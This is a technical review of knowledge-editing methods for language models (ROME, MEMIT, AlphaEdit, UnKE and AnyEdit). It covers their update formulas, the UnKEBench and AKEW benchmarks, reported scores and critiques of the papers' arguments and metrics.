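# Unstructured knowledge editing in language models: UnKE, UnKEBench and AnyEdit

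## How ROME and MEMIT edit single facts, and where they fail on longer text

Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to a trained language model so that it answers differently about a chosen subject, while leaving the rest of the model alone. Models learn most of their facts from their training text, and facts go out of date, as when a prime minister resigns or a company changes hands. Retraining a large model from scratch to fix a few such answers costs far too much. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, also had in mind companies and authors who want a model to have specific knowledge about their own products or creative work.

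An obvious alternative that takes little compute is fine-tuning, which here means briefly training the model on the new fact alone. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one false fact at a time. The model then rated the new answer as more likely than the old one every time. But on questions about similar subjects, the share for which it still rated the correct answer as more likely fell from 83% to 10%.

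Early editors were designed to change short facts. Since about 2024, researchers have also tried to edit models using whole passages, a task called unstructured knowledge editing. The problems they met come from how the early editors work.

ROME and MEMIT take each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit replaces the object. If the new object is Paris, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. Edit success measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Paraphrase tests check whether it also does so when the prompt is reworded. Locality measures how many unrelated answers stay the same. For example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

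Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test these edits. It holds 21,919 deliberately false facts that start out improbable, so a model cannot score well merely because the new answer was already likely. An edit counts as a success if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is a low bar. CounterFact tests locality with questions about subjects close to the edited one, where damage is most likely to show. zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, tests locality on a randomly chosen fact, and the same team found that this score hardly registers damage.

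### ROME: one fact, one matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one vector per token, called the hidden state. Each layer first adds the output of attention, which brings in information only from earlier tokens, and then the output of the MLP block, a small network with two weight matrices that processes each token separately. The hidden state at "Needle" therefore reflects "The Space Needle" but not the text after it.

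ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a locate-then-edit method. Such methods pick a token and a layer, find a vector there that yields the wanted output, and change weights to produce that vector. To pick the token and layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, and the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved hidden state, then measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

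Across 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME therefore edits an MLP block in a middle layer, at the subject's last token.

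ROME edits the second matrix in that block, W, which it treats as a key-value store. The input vector k is a key that represents the subject, and the output vector v = Wk is a value that carries what the model associates with that subject. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that one key returns a different value.

The key k* comes from running the subject's name through the model behind some 50 short random prefixes and averaging the vectors that enter W. The value v* takes a search. Gradient descent adjusts the vector, with all weights frozen, until putting it in place of the block's output makes the model predict "Paris". A second term in the objective holds steady the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark does not turn into something else along the way. With both vectors in hand, a closed formula gives the new matrix:

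W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first bracket is the difference between the target value and the current one. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys commonly occur, and its inverse makes the change smaller in directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Of all matrices that map k* exactly to v*, the updated matrix disturbs the stored associations least, as measured by squared error.

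In a simple example, W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,1). The gap is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1), and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the gap by the row (1,0) gives a change with rows (−1,0) and (1,0), so the new matrix has rows (0,0) and (1,1). It maps (1,0) to (0,1), as intended, and the orthogonal key (0,1) keeps its old value, (0,1). The edit changes the values of other keys in proportion to their overlap with k*. For example, the old matrix mapped (0.6,0.8) to itself, but the new one maps it to (0,1.4).

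ROME works very well on single facts. Across 7,500 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, it scored 100.0% on edit success and 96.4% on paraphrases, with locality at 75.4%, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Fifteen volunteers found its generated text more consistent with the new fact, but a little less fluent, than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues also noted that edits work in only one direction, which becomes important for passages. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because that prompt has a different subject and so a different key.

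### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated use wrecks the model. MEMIT, its successor, handles a batch in one update. Instead of forcing one key to return one value exactly, it looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new associations together. Stack the new keys as columns of a matrix K₁ and their wanted values as columns of V₁, and the change to W is

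Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the part of C above, with a weight that sets how strongly the old associations count. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that the top layer of this range should hold at the subject's last token, then goes through the layers from the bottom up and has each supply a roughly equal share of the difference.

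Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J and measured 96.7% edit success for MEMIT and 89.7% on paraphrases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0% edit success, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% in the unedited model to 0.9%.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a projection that forces the change to be zero on a large sample of existing keys (it confines the change to their null space), so the values for those keys don't change however large the edit is. The toy edit above already has this property for the key (0,1). After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had 98.9% edit success on CounterFact, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and locality still dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main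 editing scores and also tested longer runs of edits. Performance held to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000, and the gains were uneven on newer model families.

### Two tests of why passages are harder

These formulas don't limit the length of the new answer, so the search for v* can try to raise the probability of a 200-word biography just as it does for "Paris". In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to teach Llama 2 7B long passages, each paired with a question it answered. When asked the question afterwards, the edited model reproduced the passages badly, scoring 45 out of 100 with ROME and 41 with MEMIT on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The team suspected that two assumptions were responsible and tested each.

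ROME and MEMIT depend on finding the right token to edit, which is the last token of the subject. On KEBench, a benchmark of triples, moving the edit from there to the last token of the question lowered ROME's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%. On paraphrase questions, ROME's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 23.6%. This fits what ROME's developers had seen when they tried their method at every token position, so the dependence on the subject looks well supported.

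How much it explains about passages is less clear, since the test used short facts. Deng and colleagues say that subjects are hard to locate in free text, but their own example question, about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, has a perfectly findable name in it. Their other argument is better. The hidden state at "Strachey" has no access to the words that follow, so a question about the politics and a question about the family would present almost the same key, and an editor working there cannot tell them apart. Their own method, UnKE, therefore edits at the end of the question and adjusts a whole layer, attention included. (AnyEdit, a later method, starts from a different diagnosis: one edited hidden state has too little influence over a long text, wherever it sits.)

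The second assumption is that knowledge sits in particular layers. The team moved the block of five layers that MEMIT edits up and down the network and found that MEMIT's success hardly changed, for triples or for passages. They infer that knowledge is spread over the network rather than held in the early MLP blocks, and cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) in support.

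Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, did not predict where ROME would edit that fact successfully. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly and applied ROME at nine layers from bottom to top. At every layer but the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

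Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what many others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If that is right, a successful edit at layer 20 is no evidence that layer 20 held anything about the fact beforehand. A flat curve across layers doesn't show that facts are stored throughout the model, because the curve would also be flat if each fact were stored in one place and could be overwritten from any layer. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about where a model carries a fact, but they deny that it shows where to edit. They caution that they tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

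The layer test's flat curve on passages could also arise because MEMIT reproduces passages poorly at every layer.

Later work suggests that the curve is not always so flat. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer with a refined version of ROME. For GPT-2 XL on the WikiBio dataset, the best fixed layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the layer picked by causal tracing. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.68. The choice of layer can therefore matter a good deal, and causal tracing is a poor way to make it. UnKE's design may still be good even if the argument that motivated it is weak.

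### Turning the passage into triples first

Another way to handle a passage is to extract triples from the text and edit those, leaving the editor unchanged. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that shows how well this works. Each item comes in three settings: a single clean triple, a text containing the same fact, and all the triples that ChatGPT can extract from that text, without filtering. Two of the three datasets use invented facts with paragraphs written by ChatGPT. The third, WikiUpdate, uses real changes since April 2021 and summaries from Wikipedia.

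The table gives the percentage of successful edits on GPT-J in tests by Wu and colleagues. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. IKE supplies the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. The text column is empty for ROME and MEMIT because the team held that both need a triple as input. The text has no question attached, so neither method has a subject to edit at.

| Method | CounterFact: triple | CounterFact: text | CounterFact: extracted triples | WikiUpdate: triple | WikiUpdate: text | WikiUpdate: extracted triples |
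|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

MEMIT's score falls from near-perfect to 16% when the same fact is surrounded by other facts. In a sample of 100 failed MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Wu and colleagues traced only 22 to extraction errors (missing or ambiguous triples). In the other 78, the editing itself failed, and the model gave the old answer 19 times and an irrelevant one 59 times.

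In the key-value picture, one possible reason is that triples from one biography mostly share a subject. MEMIT computes its key from the subject alone, so a birth date and a public office become two different values for the same key. No matrix can return both, so least squares produces a compromise, which tends towards the midpoint if the two values are equally weighted. The midpoint between a date and a job title may be meaningless. MEMIT's rule against contradictory requests does not prevent this, because it bars only two objects for the same subject and relation.

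Experiments support this. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) measured the average distance between keys in a batch and found that edits were less effective when the keys were closer together. The distance is zero when all the edits share one subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to insert two facts into GPT-J, both in a single batch and sequentially. When the facts shared a subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first fact survived much less often than when the subjects differed.

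Wu and colleagues attribute WikiUpdate's scores of about 2% to longer texts and more intricate triples, but the direction of the edits is probably another cause. In their sample item, the test question is who heads the government of the United Kingdom, while the extracted triples all begin with Rishi Sunak. Because edits work only from subject to object, ROME could store every one of those triples perfectly without changing the answer about the United Kingdom.

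*Conflict-Aware Knowledge Editing in the Wild* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the clashes between edits with a system called CAKE. CAKE first enriches the extracted triples and arranges them in a graph that shows how the entities relate. It then builds a second graph that links any two triples whose edits would conflict, such as "Paris is in France" and "Parisian culture emphasizes fashion". A colouring algorithm gives linked triples different colours, and each colour gets its own part of the parameter space, orthogonal to the others. On AKEW with Llama 3, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy 15.43% above the second-best method, with locality about level with existing editors.

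That is good evidence that conflicts between triples reduce accuracy and that separating the triples restores some of it. However, AKEW's accuracy score counts short answers about single facts, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to produce the passage that a user asking about Strachey's career wants to read.

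## UnKE and UnKEBench: one edit for a whole passage

*UnKE* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the first draft of the paper later published as *Everything Is Editable*, introduces a different test for editing methods, in which the edited model should answer a question with the entire passage. The paper presents a benchmark for this, UnKEBench, and an editing method, UnKE, which does very well on it.

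### The benchmark

UnKEBench has 1,000 passages from ConflictQA, a dataset of texts that contradict what language models learned in training, so if an edited model recites one, the words almost certainly came from the edit. About nine in ten passages mention more than five entities, so a single triple would cover little of each passage. For each passage, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote a question that the passage answers, a paraphrase of that question, and several sub-questions about details, with answers of at most 15 tokens. The team then filtered the results. To check whether the edit damaged the model elsewhere, each item also includes some questions unrelated to the passage and five questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects.

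The team's worked example is an 85-word passage about George Rankin. It mentions two terms on a city council, a recent election as state representative and campaigning on the environment and social justice, and it concludes that Rankin is a political figure. The main question is "What is George Rankin's occupation?" and its paraphrase is "What does George Rankin do for a living?" The sub-questions cover how long Rankin has been in politics, which offices Rankin has held and which causes Rankin supports. The last sub-question repeats the main question word for word, but its expected answer is "A political figure", while the expected answer to the main question is the whole 85-word passage.

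Two automatic scores compare the model's answer with the passage. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, the Rankin passage contains the sentence "He has served as a city council member for two terms" (11 words). If the model answers "He served two terms as a city council member" (9 words), the longest common subsequence is "He served as a city council member" (7 words). In its usual form, ROUGE-L is twice the length of this subsequence divided by the total number of words in both texts, here 14/20, or 70 out of 100. If the model instead repeats the original sentence but changes "two" to "ten", the answer is false but scores 91.

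Answers that recite the passage therefore get higher ROUGE-L scores than short ones. "George Rankin is a politician" is a good reply to the main question, but it would score about 9 against the full passage.

The second score, embedding similarity, is more tolerant of rewording. A small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, times 100. Deng and colleagues call this score BERTScore, but that is the name of a different measure, which compares texts token by token. A weakness of embedding similarity is that any text on the right topic scores fairly well. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked an unedited Llama 3 8B the UnKEBench questions, and its answers scored 63.2 on embedding similarity and 23.7 on ROUGE-L.

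A score on this benchmark is evidence of a successful edit only if it is higher than the unedited model's. In the same tests, a ROME edit raised similarity to 72.2 but left ROUGE-L at 23.7, the same as with no edit. MEMIT raised ROUGE-L to 30.5. Fine-tuning selected layers lowered similarity to 40.3 and ROUGE-L to 11.4, both below the unedited model's scores.

### Stage one: finding a hidden state that yields the passage

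Llama 2 7B, the main test model, has 32 layers. UnKE works on the hidden state after layer 7 at the last token of the question. That state can reflect the whole question.

In the first stage, UnKE keeps every weight fixed and searches for a vector δ to add to this hidden state h:

k* = h + δ, with δ chosen to minimise −log P(passage | question, with h + δ in place of h)

The probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where the model predicts each token from the question and the correct tokens before it. Every token in the passage therefore affects the search, which runs for 25 steps of gradient descent. This is essentially how ROME finds v*, but at a different token and with a far longer target.

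A single vector of 4,096 numbers can determine a hundred tokens or more because attention keeps the information in k* available throughout the answer. When the model is producing the eightieth word, layers 8 to 32 can still draw on the state at the end of the question.

### Stage two: retraining one layer to produce it

In the first stage, UnKE inserts the new state directly. In the second stage, it retrains layer 7's attention and MLP together until the layer produces k* by itself when the model processes the question. The layers below stay frozen, so the inputs to layer 7 don't change.

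Write F(x, p) for the output of layer 7 at token p of text x with the new weights, and F₀(x, p) for its output with the original weights. The loss in the version that Deng and colleagues published is then

Σₜ Σₚ ‖F(t, p) − F₀(t, p)‖² + Σ_q Σ_{p<n} ‖F(q, p) − F₀(q, p)‖² + Σ_q ‖F(q, n) − k*_q‖²

where t runs over a sample of ordinary texts, q runs over the questions in the batch (often just one), and n is the last token of q.

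The final sum trains the layer to produce the new state at the end of the question. The middle sum keeps the states of the question's earlier tokens where they were, because later layers use those states too and stage one found a k* that works in their presence. The first sum is meant to protect the model's other knowledge. At each step, UnKE draws 20 random texts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, and penalises any change in their hidden states. ROME and MEMIT could solve for their new matrix with a formula because a matrix is linear, but a whole layer is not, so UnKE uses gradient descent again, for 50 steps.

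This loss contains no paraphrases. In the draft, Deng and colleagues called the middle sum the "Key Paraphrase Loss" and said it secured the right state for reworded questions. In the published paper, they renamed the same formula the "Key Causal Loss" and gave it the more modest purpose of keeping the context intact. If an edit survives rewording, it must be because the reworded question reaches layer 7 in a similar state to the original.

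The loss also leaves out the passage's own tokens. They pass through the old layer 7 during stage one and the new one in the edited model, but no term keeps their states the same. Judging by the scores below, this does little harm on the original question.

Papers differ on whether to call k* a key or a value. Deng and colleagues call it a key because they see the first seven layers as a key generator and the rest as a value generator that turns the key into words. But k* is the vector found by gradient descent, so UnKE's "key" has the same role as ROME's value. Jiang and colleagues, who wrote the update rules of both methods in one notation, label it a value.

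The table compares UnKE with MEMIT as Deng and colleagues ran them on Llama 2 7B.

| | MEMIT | UnKE |
|---|---|---|
| Token edited | Last token of the subject | Last token of the question |
| Weights changed | Second MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8 | All attention and MLP weights in layer 7 |
| How it finds the new weights | Closed formula | 50 steps of gradient descent |
| Protection for other knowledge | Statistics from about 100,000 Wikipedia samples | 20 Alpaca texts per step, plus the question's earlier tokens |
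| Time for all of UnKEBench | 27.75 hours | 10.5 hours |

When MEMIT makes a single edit, its formula makes a rank-one change to each matrix, which can only push the matrix's output along one fixed direction, by varying amounts. UnKE's update has no such restriction, and it can also alter which earlier tokens the last one attends to. UnKE's advantage does not come from changing more weights, since a layer of Llama 2 7B has about 202 million of them and MEMIT's five matrices together have about 225 million.

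The total running times make UnKE look faster relative to MEMIT than it is, because MEMIT's total includes computing the Wikipedia statistics, which is needed only once per model. When Jiang and colleagues timed single edits, MEMIT took 16.4 seconds and UnKE took 22.9.

### Scores on original and reworded questions

Deng and colleagues edited one passage at a time and restored the original weights after each. On the original question, UnKE scored 98.7 on ROUGE-L, compared with 45.1 for ROME and 41.0 for MEMIT. UnKE's score means that the edited model recited the passages almost verbatim. In one sample output, it answered a question about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law by repeating the passage word for word.

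With the other two editors, the model made things up. After the ROME edit, it credited Strachey with a key role in the Reform Act of 1832, which the passage never mentions. After the MEMIT edit, it said that Strachey had died in 1867 and then helped to pass a law in 1870. Deng and colleagues judge that both methods conveyed a few key points, such as "political". That may give the methods too much credit, because the question already mentions politics and law.

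The 98.7 is open to question because the draft had reported only 82.4 for UnKE on the same model, with the same layer, step counts and learning rates. The best check comes from another team, Jiang and colleagues, who got similar results for UnKE on newer models, with 93.3 on Llama 3 8B and 91.0 on Qwen2.5 7B. UnKE clearly can make a model reproduce a passage of this length, and it does this far better than ROME or MEMIT.

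UnKE scores much lower when the question is reworded. On Llama 2 7B, its ROUGE-L fell from 98.7 to 77.7. Jiang and colleagues found a drop to 78.4 on Llama 3 and to 67.0 on Qwen2.5. All of these scores are still well above those of ROME and MEMIT on any question. But LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method, did much better than UnKE on the reworded questions for Llama 2 7B, scoring 85.3. Deng and colleagues found that the default learning rate for LoRA in EasyEdit, a shared code library for knowledge editing, made training unstable, so they lowered it from 0.005 to 0.0002. Their result suggests that poor fine-tuning scores in this field may be due as much to settings as to fine-tuning itself.

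In the draft, Deng and colleagues argued that UnKE captures the meaning of a passage and does not merely memorise it. As evidence, they reported that raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered ROUGE-L only from 83.2 to 79.5. This is weak evidence, because a model that has memorised a text gives almost all the probability to the correct next word, so its output would also barely change with temperature. The sub-questions test meaning more directly, and UnKE scored only 42.5 out of 100 on them.

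UnKE also works for short facts. On KEBench, the benchmark of triples, it correctly answered 87.6% of the original questions and 70.4% of the paraphrases, 9.7 and 2.0 percentage points more than ROME. UnKE edits at the end of the question, where ROME's accuracy had dropped sharply. It probably succeeds there because it retrains the whole layer.

### Human ratings

Deng and colleagues checked the automatic scores by having three people who knew the field rate 36 answers per method from 1 to 5.

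| Method | Correctness | Similarity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.70 |
| ROME | 3.39 | 3.59 | 3.64 |
| MEMIT | 3.25 | 3.70 | 3.72 |

The raters agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They ranked UnKE first on every criterion, and the gap of more than a point on correctness is unlikely to be noise.

The team also reports that human and automatic scores correlate very strongly, at 0.98 for ROUGE-L and correctness. This is much weaker evidence for the automatic metrics than it seems. The reported p-values match a sample of five data points, presumably one average for each of the five methods rated. Two of those methods were forms of fine-tuning that had severely damaged the model and scored between 1 and 1.5, while UnKE scored close to 5. Almost any sensible metric would correlate well across such a wide spread. Whether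 ROUGE-L can tell a good answer from a slightly wrong one, as with "two terms" and "ten terms", remains untested.

### Which parts of the method matter

Deng and colleagues removed terms from the loss to see what each contributes. The term that holds the question's earlier tokens in place proved essential. Without it, similarity on the original question fell from 99.6 to 21.2. An unedited model would probably score much higher than that, so the output was presumably close to gibberish.

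More surprisingly, removing the term for the sampled texts raised the scores on paraphrases. A plausible reason is that this term limits how far the edit spreads to other inputs, including reworded questions. If so, UnKE scores lower on paraphrases partly because it protects unrelated knowledge, and giving this term less weight would raise those scores but weaken that protection.

The choice of layer also affects UnKE's performance. The table gives its ROUGE-L scores on Llama 2 7B when Deng and colleagues edited progressively higher layers.

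| Layer | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.6 | 69.6 |
| 6 | 97.5 | 72.6 |
| 7 | 98.7 | 77.7 |
| 8 | 98.7 | 82.1 |
| 9 | 94.1 | 78.4 |
| 10 | 85.4 | 72.7 |
| 12 | 63.6 | 57.2 |

Deng and colleagues chose layer 7, which did slightly better than layer 8 on the sub-questions, although layer 8 was just as good on the original question and 4.4 points better on the paraphrase. Performance fell sharply after layer 9, which is hard to reconcile with one of the arguments for UnKE, that MEMIT's success hardly depends on the layer. They suggest that the hidden state in deeper layers is hard to change because it already contains the answer the model is about to give. Alternatively, a deeper edit may leave too few layers above it to turn one vector into a long text.

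Datta and colleagues found that the best layer differs between models but varies little between datasets, so layer 7 is not a safe default for a new model. They also tested R-ROME, another team's refinement of ROME, on 135 UnKEBench passages with Llama 2 7B. Choosing the layer with their gradient-based method instead of causal tracing raised ROUGE-1, a count of shared single words, from 53.1 to 64.9. UnKE scores 98.8 on that measure, so a better layer would close only a small part of the gap.

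### A test of damage that can hardly fail

Deng and colleagues used MMLU questions to check that editing doesn't harm the model's general abilities. Llama 2 7B scored 29.8% before UnKE edits at layer 7 and 29.7% after. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. An edit that erased everything the model knew about these subjects would therefore lower the score by less than five points.

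The low starting score probably reflects how the team ran the test, since Datta and colleagues measured 40% to 43% on MMLU for Llama 2 7B after editing it. The result at layer 7 is consistent with UnKE being harmless, but a test that could barely detect damage would give the same result. Later researchers wanted a more sensitive test, and *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) introduced UnKEBench-Loc, which extends the benchmark with three more types of locality data.

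## AnyEdit: editing a long text chunk by chunk

UnKE relies on one altered hidden state to produce a whole passage. Jiang and colleagues doubt that one state is enough for long texts, so their method, AnyEdit, alters one for every 40 or 50 tokens. AnyEdit is unrelated to the image-editing dataset of the same name by Yu, Chow and colleagues (2025).

### The efficacy barrier

Jiang and colleagues call the limit on single-state edits the "efficacy barrier" and give two reasons for it. First, if a text is very improbable under the unedited model, as a particular piece of code would be, the edit has to raise its probability a great deal, and one state may lack the capacity to do that. Second, attention tends to weaken with distance, so a change at the end of the question may hardly affect the later part of a long answer.

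They tested each reason by making MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B. In the first experiment, they sampled 200 items from each category of knowledge, including triples, and compared the target's probability before the edit with the success of the edit. Targets in formats such as code and mathematics started with low probabilities, and MEMIT edited them poorly. But these texts are also longer than triples, and longer texts usually have lower probabilities, so the experiment can hardly separate the effects of format and length.

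In the second experiment, the team cut texts to different lengths before editing. They also added random noise to the question, as in causal tracing, and measured how much the probability of the target changed. With longer targets, the noise had less effect and the edits failed more often. The noise result is ambiguous because when the first 80 tokens of a biography are in the context, they largely determine the 81st, so noise in the question has little effect. For the same reason, the edit may need to do little to produce the 81st token.

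Tian, He and colleagues (2026) measured the fading more directly in *AnyEdit++*. In an unedited Llama 3.1 8B, they computed how strongly small changes to earlier hidden states affect the state at the last token. The effect fell by orders of magnitude beyond a distance of a few tokens. Chunks of 40 tokens still work, although this result alone would seem to rule them out. A likely explanation is that edits can be much larger than the changes measured, since AnyEdit's settings allow the added vector to be up to four times as long as the original state.

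Jiang and colleagues also state the barrier as a proposition, which they describe as an upper bound on the success of single-state editing:

η = (1/N) Σᵢ sign( P(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) − max P(Y′ | Xᵢ) )

Here Xᵢ is a question, Yᵢ is its target and Y′ ranges over all other outputs. The probabilities come from the model with the best single altered state in place. An edit counts +1 if the target is the most probable output and −1 otherwise, so three successes in four edits give η = 0.5. This definition of success does not include text length, and the team does not prove that η falls as texts get longer.

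UnKE altered only one state for each near-verbatim recitation, which is also evidence against a strict barrier at the length of an UnKEBench passage. MEMIT's failure on such passages must therefore have other causes as well.

### The four steps, and which token to edit

AnyEdit splits the target text into chunks, locates a token and layer for each chunk, and searches for a hidden state at that token and layer that makes the model produce the chunk. It then updates the weights so that the model yields all of these hidden states. Chunks can end at sentence boundaries or after a fixed number of tokens. The main experiments use non-overlapping chunks of 40 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 for Qwen2.5.

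Jiang and colleagues describe the choice of token in two incompatible ways. In their four-step account, they edit the last token of chunk k to make chunk k more probable. That cannot work, because a hidden state affects only the tokens after it. In their introduction, they edit the last token of the current chunk to produce the next chunk, which can work. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), who re-ran AnyEdit and built on it in *μKE*, specify the last token before each chunk, as do Tian and colleagues in *AnyEdit++*.

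For a 120-token passage in three chunks, the edits are therefore as follows.

| Altered state | Text it should produce | Text already in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | Tokens 1–40 | Question |
| Token 40 of the passage | Tokens 41–80 | Question and tokens 1–40 |
| Token 80 of the passage | Tokens 81–120 | Question and tokens 1–80 |

AnyEdit searches for the states in this order. For chunk Yₖ, up to 25 steps of gradient descent look for the vector δₖ that minimises

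−log P(Yₖ | X, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁)

when added to the state before that chunk. The vectors from earlier chunks stay in place during the search. The search for the third state, for example, runs with the first two already altered.

AnyEdit changes the weights only after all three searches. It uses MEMIT's formula, with the three keys and three values as matrix columns, and edits layers 4 to 8. A variant, AnyEdit*, uses UnKE's update and retrains layer 7 until it produces all three states.

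When the edited model answers the question, the first altered state guides it in writing tokens 1 to 40. If it writes them correctly, token 40 produces the second key, and the updated weights return the second altered state. An early mistake can break this chain. Su and colleagues used AnyEdit to teach Qwen2.5 7B a poem about rain. The model got the first line right but wrote "so spread" instead of "widespread" in the second. It drifted further from there and was writing a different poem by the third stanza, probably because the wrong words produced a different key at the end of the first chunk.

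### What the mutual-information argument leaves unproved

Jiang and colleagues justify this procedure with information theory. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is that amount when C is already known. The argument starts by equating a more probable target with a larger I(X; Y | h′), where h′ is the altered state. With K chunks, the chain rule gives one term per chunk:

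I(X; Y | h′₁, …, h′_K) = Σₖ I(X; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁, h′₁, …, h′_K)

The team then removes every state except h′ₖ from the k-th term. Their grounds are that later states cannot affect earlier text, and that a known chunk makes the states inside it redundant. The result is equal to a difference:

I(X; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁, h′ₖ) = I(X, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁; Yₖ | h′ₖ) − I(Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁; Yₖ | h′ₖ)

The first term on the right resembles AnyEdit's procedure of producing each chunk from the question and the chunks before it. The proof drops the second term on the grounds that X is given, but that doesn't follow. The second term measures how much information the earlier chunks carry about the next one, which is a lot in any coherent text. It also depends on h′ₖ, so dropping it can change which state comes out as best. And if "given" means that X is one fixed question, then X has no uncertainty, and the left-hand side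 is zero whatever the edit does.

A simpler argument supports the search just as well. The probability of the passage is P(Y₁ | X) × P(Y₂ | X, Y₁) × P(Y₃ | X, Y₁, Y₂), so raising each factor raises that probability. If each factor is 0.9, the probability of the full passage is about 0.73.

Both arguments apply only when the altered states are inserted directly. The last step has to find a single set of weights that produces all of them, and the derivation doesn't show that such weights exist. Jiang and colleagues say their formulation eliminates interference between states, but interference can return at this step, just as MEMIT blends the values of triples that share a subject.

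Tian and colleagues worked out the size of the blend for a single edited matrix. Let kₜ be the key for chunk t and δₜ the change it needs. After the update, chunk j receives

δⱼ(kⱼᵀAkⱼ) + Σ_{t≠j} δₜ(kₜᵀAkⱼ), with A = (λC + Σₜ kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

where C describes ordinary keys and λ sets how strongly the update protects them. The first part is the chunk's own change, and the sum is crosstalk from the other chunks. As a toy example, take two keys of length 1 and let λC be the identity matrix. If the keys are orthogonal, each chunk receives half of its own change and none of the other's. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, each receives 45% of its own and 16% of the other's. Whether this ruins an edit depends on the actual keys, so the scores have to settle it.

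### Scores on passages

The table gives the ROUGE-L scores that Jiang and colleagues measured on UnKEBench. They also applied chunking to AlphaEdit.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: paraphrase | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Qwen2.5 7B: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| AnyEdit (MEMIT with chunks) | 93.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 25.9 | 42.8 | 38.3 |
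| AlphaEdit with chunks | 80.9 | 72.2 | 98.1 | 83.4 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| AnyEdit* (UnKE with chunks) | 99.7 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 82.6 |

These figures come from the appendix. In the paper's main table, AnyEdit's paraphrase score on Llama 3 is 95.6, which is probably a copying error, since the appendix lists 95.6 as AnyEdit's embedding similarity.

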